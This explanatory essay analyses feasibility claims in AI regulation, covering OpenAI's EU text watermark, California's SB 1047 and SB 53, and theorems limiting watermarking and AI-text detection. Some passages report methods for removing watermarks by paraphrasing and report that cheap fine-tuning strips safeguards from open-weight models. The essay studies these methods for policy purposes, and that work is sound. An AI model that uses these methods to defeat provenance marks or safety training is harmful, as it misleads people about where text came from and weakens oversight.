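# Technical Feasibility Demonstrations in Disputes over AI Safety Requirements

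## What a feasibility demonstration is and which claims it can answer

Legislators in several countries want to require AI developers to mark machine-written text, report accidents, and let outsiders inspect their models. Developers and their allies often reply that such requirements are impossible or too expensive to meet. A feasibility demonstration is a working implementation or a measurement offered as evidence that companies can meet such a requirement. It may be a piece of software, a trial run of a reporting form, or a calculation of how much a safeguard adds to computing costs.

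OpenAI's text watermark shows why the exact claim matters. A text watermark is a hidden signal in a model's choice of words, which a matching detector can find. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had such a watermark and had not released it. The newspaper quoted a person who said release was "just a matter of pressing a button", in a passage reprinted by Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that the method existed and did not claim that it failed to work. OpenAI worried that anyone could strip the signal with a translation program or a second model, that the tool might stigmatise non-native English speakers who write with AI, and that even rare false alarms would add up over a large volume of text.

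Two years later OpenAI announced, in a note added to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it would mark text in the European Union "to comply with the EU AI Act". The watermark went live in ChatGPT in November 2026, according to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, which cites Le Monde. The law may not be the whole explanation, since OpenAI may well have improved the method in the meantime. But the objections of 2024 remain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". The release showed that a large developer could ship a watermark, but whether the watermark does much good is still an open question.

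### Five meanings of "unworkable"

Opponents of a duty who call it unworkable may be making any of five claims, and each calls for different evidence.

| "Unworkable" as | The claim in full | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No method can reach the goal, at any price or date | An instance that reaches the same goal under the same assumptions, or proof that the rule sets a lower goal |
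| Not possible yet | Nobody today has a method that does what the rule asks | A method that works now, under the conditions the rule covers |
| Too expensive | Methods exist, but cost more than the firms can bear | A measured cost for the kind of firm the rule covers, beside a stated limit |
| Ineffective or harmful | Firms can comply, and the duty will still miss its purpose or do damage | Tests against people who try to defeat the measure, and a count of its errors and their victims |
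| Impossible to verify | Firms can comply, but no outsider can tell whether they have | A check by someone outside the firm that catches planted violations and clears honest firms |

The claim of impossibility in principle needs an impossibility result, a mathematical proof that no method can meet a stated goal under stated assumptions. A working system cannot contradict a correct proof. If both look sound, they concern different goals, and the dispute is about which goal the rule sets. For instance, a proof that a determined opponent can always remove a watermark has little bearing on a duty to mark text as it leaves the model.

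A claim that something is "not possible yet" can become outdated, and it is a better argument for a later deadline than for having no rule. Marino and Lane's *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) makes a claim between "not possible yet" and "impossible". It argues that perhaps no amount of human effort could keep large, constantly changing AI systems within the law at the necessary speed, and that only algorithms will manage it. It sketches a loop in which an "Inspector" program diagnoses breaches and a "Mechanic" program repairs them. The case against manual work rests on how fast systems are growing and changing, not on a trial in which human assessors fell behind, so one well-documented firm that kept a fast-changing system compliant by hand would seriously weaken it. Unusually for a claim about feasibility, the paper also states what its own solution would have to achieve,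 including accurate findings, few false verdicts of compliance and short delays, and specifies a benchmark for measuring it.

A claim that compliance costs too much needs to state the cost and the limit it exceeds. Marino and Lane cite a 2021 estimate that compliance with the AI Act could take up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and another that puts the cost for some types of system as high as €400,000. The first estimate was based on a draft, since the Act entered into force only in 2024. The second is hard to judge without knowing the size of the project, because €400,000 is 40% of a €1 million budget but 0.4% of a €100 million one. A prototype cannot refute either figure unless its builders recorded their costs.

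A firm can lose customers by adopting a safety measure. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) mentions a company survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if OpenAI added a watermark. Some of them would presumably have moved to a rival without one. If rivals had to watermark their text too, users would no longer have that option, so a firm's losses from acting alone can overstate its losses from the same measure under a general rule.

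Whether a measure is ineffective depends on its purpose, which people in these disputes often leave unstated. In OpenAI's own tests, according to Search Engine Journal, swapping a quarter of the words for synonyms cut detection of AI-generated text from about 92% to 17%. That is close to failure for a rule meant to catch careful forgers. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* proposes the more modest aim of making evasion harder so that people can identify most AI-generated content, and predicts that watermarks will be of limited use in high-stakes settings. The test result is much less damaging to that aim, since many people never edit what they paste. Harm has to be measured separately, because a high detection rate does not help people whose writing is wrongly flagged. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts will flag about 10,000 of every million that people wrote.

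Verification can fail even when compliance succeeds. For example, a company may filter its training data exactly as a law demands but be unable to prove this to a regulator without handing over the data. Marino and Lane call for "remote attestation", a way to confirm facts about a system without direct access to it, and report that researchers still consider it an open problem, though several groups are trying out methods. A demonstration that compliance can be verified has to involve a sceptic, because a company that checks its own compliance, however well, shows only that it can comply.

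Evidence against one of the five claims sometimes refutes others too. A firm that runs a measure at a known and tolerable cost has refuted "impossible", "not yet" and, for firms like itself, "too expensive". A prototype alone, however, does not show what the measure would cost, and evidence about cost does not show whether the measure works against adversaries or whether outsiders can check it. An opponent of the requirement who loses on one claim can therefore move to the next without contradiction, and sometimes with good reason. The demonstrator can save everyone time by getting the opponent to say which claim is in dispute before building anything.

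### What one working instance proves

A feasibility demonstration works like an existence proof in mathematics, where a single example proves that something exists. If one firm does what a rule asks, that refutes the claim that no firm can. It adds very little support to the claim that every covered firm can, since the others may be unable to.

The gap between the two matters because rules often cover firms quite unlike the one that gave the demonstration. OpenAI controls its model and the servers it runs on. Under the EU marking duty, as GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026) explains, a software maker that builds another company's model into its own product and sells it under its own name may also have to comply. Such a firm cannot change how the model chooses words unless its supplier lets it. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI offers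 outside developers a switch for select models, so the demonstration extends to some of them, but not to firms whose suppliers offer no switch.

The instance also has to meet the rule's actual goal, not an easier one. Whether a test can show this depends partly on sample size. Suppose a rule allows a false positive rate (the share of unmarked texts that a detector wrongly flags) of 1%, and a researcher runs a detector on 100 human texts without a false alarm. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of that result would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only rates above roughly 3%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 texts without a false alarm.

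A measure that meets a rule's requirements may still not answer the question people care about. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports OpenAI's concessions that a detected watermark does not reveal how much human judgement went into a text, who owns it or who the user was, and that a missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote it. A legislator can also accept every result from a demonstration and still think the requirement unwise for policy reasons that a working prototype cannot settle, such as its burden on privacy or the belief that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

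A failed demonstration is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that one team did not succeed with one method and one budget. Repeated failures by capable people who wanted to succeed and published what they tried make "not possible yet" more credible. They cannot establish impossibility in principle, because a method nobody has thought of might work, and only a proof that covers every method can rule that out.

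### Where feasibility enters the law

A bill is a proposal and binds nobody. Legislators can amend it, as they did with California's frontier AI bills. It becomes a statute once the legislature has passed it and, in most American states, the governor has signed it or let it stand. In the EU, the European Commission proposes a regulation, the Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt it, and it then applies directly in every member state. A regulation can begin to apply years after it is adopted. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 50, which contains the marking duty, began to apply only on 2 August 2026.

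Guidelines and codes of practice supplement the statute but are less binding. Guidelines set out how an authority reads the law. The European Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. DLA Piper (2026) summarises them as requiring that the origin of AI output be marked, detectable and verifiable. A code of practice describes concrete steps that companies may adopt. Independent experts drafted the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) holds that following the code creates a presumption of compliance, meaning that an authority would have to show that a signatory broke the law. The Commission makes a slightly weaker claim, calling the code a voluntary tool with which companies can demonstrate compliance.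 The underlying duty is mandatory, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Feasibility arguments affect a requirement differently at each stage. While a bill is pending, they bear on whether the duty should exist. In amendments, they lead to exceptions and deadlines. For example, an amending regulation of July 2026 gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. In codes, they lead to thresholds. The EU code does not call for watermarks in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words), a length at which detectors have little evidence to work with.

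Some laws make technical feasibility part of the requirement itself. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires marks that are as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as technology allows, and authorities weigh the cost of implementation and the limits of each format when they judge compliance, as GeekWeek reports. If a rival shows that a better watermark is possible at a similar price, the demonstration both answers an objection and makes the requirement stricter for everyone. Desmarais points out in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that the law sets no clear benchmark for how well a watermark must work, so OpenAI cannot be sure that its own is good enough.

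### Feasibility as a matter of degree

Scholars who compare AI laws also grade feasibility instead of answering yes or no. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses the policies of seven countries and the EU. It scores each criterion by matching the policy's text to ranked descriptions, called ordered anchors, and cites the provision that supports each score. Part of the assessment covers whether the responsible institutions have the legal authority, expertise and continuing funds to implement what the policy promises.

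The framework scores legal force separately. Singapore can score highly for describing a practice in detail and get a different score for whether anyone has to follow it. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it relies on information requests, guidance and public disclosure and imposes no fines on companies. The framework covers what governments have put in writing and does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds. It mostly concerns feasibility for the state, where a laboratory result helps least, because even a perfect detector is of little use to an agency with nobody to run it.

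Demonstrators can grade their results by reporting which conditions a test has met and which it has not, which tells a legislator more than the word "feasible". A proof of concept shows that a measure works under laboratory conditions, before anyone has tested scale, cost or hostile users. A watermark that one company runs for its own customers ranks higher, but well below a measure that every covered firm can operate in every language, even when people try to remove it.

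Producing or judging a demonstration starts with the text of the rule, since there is no point in refuting a claim about a duty the bill does not contain. If the opponent relies on a theorem, the next step is to check whether its assumptions hold, because building the measure is pointless if the theorem applies. The tests then cover whether a laboratory result holds in deployment, how well the measure withstands people trying to defeat it, and, for duties such as customer checks and incident reports, whether an office can carry them out. Outside audits also face the objection that inspection would expose trade secrets. Cost comes after the tests, because there is little point in pricing a measure that fails them, followed by the interests of whoever is making the claims. The result is ready for lawmakers only after these steps. Sometimes nobody has built the measure, and the legislature has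 to decide whether to set the requirement anyway, and for what date.

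## Restating the claim against the text of the rule: California's frontier AI bills

A claim that developers cannot meet a duty depends on the duty's exact wording, which keeps changing while a bill is pending. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 to make the developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone. Some of the best-known objections were fair criticisms of an early version, but opponents kept repeating them after amendments removed the clauses they attacked.

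### Whom the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed, applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) using at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

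Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and comparable harm from a model that acted with little human oversight.

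In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, argued that developers could not possibly predict every use of their models. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported her view that this was especially true of novice coders and entrepreneurs. By then the bill had a $100 million threshold for training costs, so it placed no duties on such people. The complaint would have been stronger in April, when the definition had no cost threshold and included models expected to match the performance of a 10^26 model on common benchmarks. As training methods improve, a much smaller company could build such a model. Li and others also argued that small firms would suffer indirectly, because large developers would stop releasing models for them to build on. The cost threshold does not answer that argument, which is about harm rather than feasibility.

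### The safety determination before training

The earliest versions made the hardest demand. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, while allowing a margin for safety and considering what others might do to the model after training.

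CalChamber called the certainty this required "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to certify safety before they started testing. Both objections omit that a developer unable to make the determination could still train the model, provided it secured the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), kept the ability to shut the model down and followed a written protocol. It then had to test the finished model and see whether it could now make the determination. The text forbade training only if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

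The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also offered a shortcut, which let a developer clear a planned model by showing that it would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or had already qualified. A company some way behind the leaders could have managed this, but the shortcut was no use for a model meant to outperform all earlier ones, because the developer would have had to forecast abilities that nobody can measure until the model exists. The objection was therefore right for those models, at least before training.

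Testing the finished model did not remove the difficulty either, because the text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that favours open development, called this "nearly impossible to meet", since fine-tuning could add almost anything. This slightly overstates the problem. The definition covered only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, so an ability that anyone could add to a small model would not have counted. But the clause set no limit on the experts' time or money. If ten experts failed to make a model dangerous with $100,000 of computing, twenty might still succeed with $1 million, so a developer had no way to know when it had tested enough. A demonstration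 could have helped by proposing a budget and showing the results for an existing model.

The April amendments made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed it, so later criticism of it no longer applied to the bill.

Because developers had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury, some claimed they could go to jail for a wrong prediction. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that perjury in California requires stating as true something one knows to be false. A developer that made a good-faith error could also stay in compliance by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and not operating the model until the developer met the other duties. Wiener still dropped the perjury provision in August.

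### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) summarises the June text as calling for a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Opponents read this as a demand for proof that no use of a model could ever cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech wrote that such confidence was "virtually impossible". They were right, but the bill did not require it. According to Brookings, the bill's text at the time stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Financial auditors also use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence.

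The researchers in effect claimed that a duty was impossible in principle to meet, but that duty was stricter than the one in the bill. No demonstration could have refuted the claim, but quoting the clause was enough to show that it didn't apply to the bill.

The clause was still hard to apply because it specified what level of confidence was not required but left open how much was enough. Brookings concedes that it is difficult to bring out the full abilities of large models and that the industry's methods for doing so are still developing. An opponent could fairly have argued that no developer yet knew what evidence would give reasonable assurance, which is a claim that the duty is "not possible yet".

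In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of tort law, under which people can sue others for careless harm. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Under the old standard, a court would examine how confident a developer could be in the outcome. Under the new one, it would examine what the developer did, and a careful developer can still produce a model that causes a disaster. The final text told courts to consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* argues that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law,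 which makes it very hard to call the duty impossible. Brookings thought the change probably reduced rigour and increased legal certainty.

Another change in August was an outright concession to a feasibility objection. Earlier versions required developers to specify their tests before training. Calvin acknowledged that testing can be iterative and that "it might not be possible to specify tests upfront", so the final text required developers to record the tests before release.

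Opponents kept using the old argument. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a trade association of internet companies and its allies, correctly cites the new standard of reasonable care. It then quotes eight members of Congress who thought it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". The final bill did not require anyone to certify an outcome. It required a senior officer to sign an annual statement that included an assessment of the risk that the company's own protocol might not be enough to prevent a critical harm, so a company could hardly comply without admitting that some risk remained.

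Democrats on the House Science Committee raised a better objection, calling the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped". Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied for Encode Justice, another sponsor, that several leading developers had already agreed to such testing in voluntary commitments to the White House. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) adds commitments that companies made in Seoul and a draft testing guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

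Those replies have limited force. A promise to test shows only that a company expects to be able to run tests, and even a completed test may reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. But the weakness of the tests is only a limited objection to the bill, because its duty of reasonable care would have judged developers by what a sensible developer could do with the methods available. The immature science is a better argument against the ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, since a developer needs some estimate of the risk to know whether the ban applies.

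### Shutdown and derivatives

Objections to the shutdown duty had much more substance. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and the original developer cannot turn off those copies. The AI Alliance asked how a shutdown could work for such a model and complained that the bill did not specify this.

The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every machine "within custody, control, or possession of a person". It defined "person" as practically any individual or organisation, so a literal reading required the developer to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers. No company that released its weights could do that. In May, Wiener (2024) insisted in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. Brookings states that earlier versions "unambiguously"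 required developer control, but the April wording does not support that.

The bill's text did not match Wiener's stated intent until August. The June version limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but set no such limit for "a covered model." Li complained during this period that the "kill switch" would end open development, and Brookings accepts that the wording could have caused confusion. The final text covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so developers could comply by being able to stop the copies on their own systems, which does not require new science.

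The amendment made the shutdown duty feasible by removing it for copies outside the developer's control, which are the hardest to shut down. Once somebody has downloaded a dangerous model, the developer's ability to switch off its own copy does little good. Opponents could therefore no longer call the clause impossible to meet for open-weight models, but other sceptics could call it ineffective.

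A separate dispute concerned who was responsible for a derivative, a model that someone else had changed. According to Brookings, the 16 May version let a developer alter another company's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. Later thresholds fixed this by making anyone who fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough its new developer. Below the threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause or materially enable a critical harm, but it was not responsible for harms to which its model had not materially contributed.

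The AI Alliance had asked the legislature to limit developers' duties to models they control. Wiener accepted this limit for the shutdown requirement but not for safeguards, which left a problem for open-weight developers. Brookings reports that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that releasing a dangerous model's weights was careless in itself. A company could always comply by keeping its weights private. The dispute was over whether it could comply and still release them, which depends on whether safeguards can survive retraining.

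The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $2.50 is neither a covered model nor, under this clause, a derivative, although people strip safeguards through cheap fine-tuning. Other clauses still required the developer to test for the effects of fine-tuning, and a court might have read the definition more sensibly. But neither side's account of the derivatives rule matches the final text.

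### Audits and customer checks

Successive drafts changed the start date of the audit duty more than its purpose. The June text would have required developers to obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor starting in 2028. The August text required annual audits starting in 2026 and required a state agency to write binding rules for auditors. When Wiener tried again in 2025, a committee proposed delaying audits until 2030 so that the small AI auditing industry could grow. All three dates rest on guesses about how soon there would be enough qualified auditors. A trial audit would help settle that question, especially if it came with a count of the firms able to repeat it.

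The bill also required operators of large computing clusters, groups of connected machines that can perform at least 10^20 operations per second, to run know-your-customer checks. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who they were, how they paid and what the work was for, and assess whether they meant to train such a model. At 10^20 operations per second, reaching the 10^26 threshold takes nearly 12 days at full capacity, so few customers of a cluster that size would trigger a check. The March text had asked operators to assess whether customers intended to deploy a covered model, which is much harder to infer from a booking because running a model can take far less computing power than training it. Neither the AI Alliance statement nor CalChamber's summary of its objections mentions the customer checks.

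### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's choice of which models to regulate. He did not claim that developers would be unable to carry out its duties, and he agreed that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

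Under the five meanings of "unworkable", this is a claim that the bill would be ineffective. A working shutdown system or a model protocol would not have answered it, but evidence about whether hazardous capabilities appear in models below the threshold might have, such as results from running the same tests on small and large models. The bill's text partly supported Newsom. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted.

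Another of Newsom's reasons, that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, fits the text less well. The duties did apply to a large model whatever people used it for, but they concerned mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

The table sets the main objections beside the wording they attacked.

| Clause and version | Objection | Wording in the bill | Meaning of "unworkable" |
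|---|---|---|---|
| Positive safety determination, March | CalChamber: the certainty is impracticable or impossible to obtain | "Reasonably exclude the possibility"; a developer without the determination could train under safeguards | Not possible yet, for the most capable models |
| Capabilities added by fine-tuning, April | AI Alliance: nearly impossible to meet | Included abilities that outside experts could bring out, with no limit on effort | Not possible yet |
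| Reasonable assurance, June | Caltech researchers: virtually impossible | Excluded "full certainty or practical certainty" | Impossible in principle, but for a duty the bill did not contain |
| Full shutdown, April | AI Alliance: developers lose control of released models | Covered copies in the possession of "a person" | Impossible for open weights, until the August text limited the duty to models the developer controls |
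| Testing before release, August | House Science Committee Democrats: evaluations are underdeveloped | Reasonable care, judged partly against comparable developers | Not possible yet, though the standard allows for immature methods |
| Thresholds, August | Newsom: smaller models may be as dangerous | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Ineffective |

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to implement them, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It keeps the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but relies mainly on disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, explains that the bill prescribed no particular standard for safety plans but required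 developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The draft also barred developers from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks and required them to justify publicly any material change to their plans.

The signed law, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers. It also keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but makes those provisions depend on a budget appropriation.

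SB 53 drops most of the clauses that opponents had called infeasible. It has no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and no requirement that operators of computing clusters check their customers. The Assembly committee wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but stressed that this would not oblige them to have that ability. The signed law also omits the audit duty proposed for 2030.

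There was little doubt that the largest companies could meet the requirements that remain in SB 53. In 2024 the Assembly committee noted that SB 1047's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers claimed to follow. TIME reported that a letter from prominent supporters of that bill, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, made a similar point about voluntary commitments. SB 53 turns much of that practice into a legal duty that the state can enforce. This makes it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly, but a company with a weak plan can comply by publishing the plan and following it. SB 53's penalties are also smaller, capped at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model above the cost floor, that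 maximum would have been at least $10 million.

The remaining objection is that disclosure may not make anyone safer, and a prototype cannot settle that. In a useful demonstration, outsiders would check whether a company followed its published framework and report what they could not verify. The July draft would have helped them by requiring developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce the developers' risk assessments.

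New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to developers of similar size from January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, the same period as in SB 1047. New York and California do not define incidents identically, but a developer that says it needs 15 days to report to California will often have to report the same event to New York within three days.

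## Reading an impossibility theorem before accepting it in a policy argument

The Caltech researchers who called SB 1047's "reasonable assurance" virtually impossible were criticizing a stricter duty than the one in the bill. The same mistake is easier to make with an impossibility theorem, because the proof is sound and few people in a committee room can read it. Quoting the theorem's conclusion without its assumptions can make it seem to apply to every rule on the subject.

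Nobody has to follow the whole proof to find out whether a theorem bears on a bill. It is usually enough to read the theorem's statement, the definitions before it and the bill itself, with four questions in mind:

- What goal does the theorem rule out?
- Against which adversary does it rule that goal out?
- What resources do the adversary and the defender have, such as computing time, access to the model or knowledge of a secret key?
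- Does the law demand that goal, against that adversary?

A proof that no lock can stop every burglar would be a strong argument against a law requiring burglar-proof locks, but a weak one against a law requiring locks on front doors.

### Removing a watermark

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under assumptions they consider natural. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of word edits, and at a minimum survives copying and pasting. Zhang and colleagues say they do not study weak watermarks.

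The attacker in the proof has two tools, called oracles, which are devices that answer queries and whose inner workings the proof ignores. A quality oracle scores any response to the original prompt. A perturbation oracle makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words, and has a nonzero chance of preserving the quality. The attacker does not need the secret key, a model as strong as the watermarked one, or knowledge of which watermarking scheme was used. The attacker also does not have to preserve the meaning of the text. For example, someone who wants to pass off a watermarked essay as their own needs only an essay that would get the same grade.

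The attacker makes one small change to the watermarked text, keeps the result if it is at least as good as the original, and otherwise discards it and tries another change. Repeating this many times produces a random walk among good answers to the prompt. The theorem assumes that a series of small changes can turn any good answer into any other without passing through bad ones, and that the walk does not fall into a fixed cycle. Under those conditions, the chance that a long enough walk ends at any given answer no longer depends on where it began.

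The secret key influenced only the starting point, so the final text is unrelated to it. A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags a text unrelated to its key at most 1% of the time, so it will almost always miss this one. Better design cannot fix this, because any detector that rarely flags innocent texts must leave nearly all good answers unflagged, and the walk ends among those.

The simplified version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about half of one minus the false positive rate, or 45% for a detector with a false positive rate of 10%. The rate is halved because this version assumes only that the attacker can move step by step between any two answers of roughly median quality or better. A fuller version extends the assumption to worse answers and brings the success rate close to the maximum of 90%.

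The theorem does not give the length of the walk, which grows with the "mixing time", the number of steps until the walk's position barely depends on where it started. The theorem would still hold if the mixing time were a trillion steps, but the attack would be impractical. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran the attack. On 200-token news texts, it brought average detection scores for three published watermarks below the usual 5% threshold, and GPT-4 judged the altered texts only slightly worse.

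*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions more directly. After as many as 1,000 edits, the researchers asked language models which of two starting texts an edited text had come from, using stronger models where the first failed. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the walk still depended on its starting text. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong approvals and missed ones. On average the attack removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% after the researchers discounted texts that human reviewers thought had got worse.

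This is good evidence that the theorem's assumptions failed for these editing tools, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. Editing a text until it no longer resembles the original is enough to remove a watermark, but a text can also lose its watermark while still resembling the original. The averages also include weak tools that a sensible attacker would not choose. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the three watermarks in 75% of cases, and in 49% after human review.

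Whether the theorem defeats a law depends on the law's wording. It does not defeat the marking duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, because that duty requires only what is technically feasible. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that the result of Zhang and colleagues does not make every deployed watermark useless.

Harel-Canada and colleagues read Zhang and colleagues' theorem much more broadly. They write that it threatens to leave "no viable path" to enforce ethical standards or trace misuse, and then set out to show that its assumptions fail. But even if every assumption holds, the theorem rules out only a watermark that always survives, and weaker watermarks can still help. Zhang and colleagues list uses for them, including keeping AI text out of training data, making cheating and misinformation harder, and tracing exact copies.

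### Telling machine text from human text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every detector, including ones that nobody has invented:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the machine and human sources of text differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. If 70% of machine texts and 10% of human texts fall into some set, and no other set has a larger gap, TV is 0.6. TV is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

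The bound follows from this definition. At any setting, a detector flags some set of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible catch rate over all false positive rates gives the bound. For TV = 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For TV = 0.6, it is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.92.

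An AUROC of 0.92 can mislead a lawmaker. A detector can reach it when the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.6, but at a false positive rate of 1% that detector can catch at most 61% of machine texts. With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 21%. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of 0.89, at which human and machine text hardly overlap. A school that must avoid false accusations is therefore in a worse position than the AUROC suggests.

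Unlike the watermark-removal theorem, this bound does not depend on an adversary, and it holds even for detectors with unlimited computing power. But the prediction that detection will become harder depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and support it with experiments on a small artificial language and on the GPT-2 family of models from 2019, where larger models came closer to the text they imitated. To make the GPT-2 calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This grouping can only reduce the measured distance, so the results are lower limits on TV, and a falling lower limit does not prove that TV itself fell.

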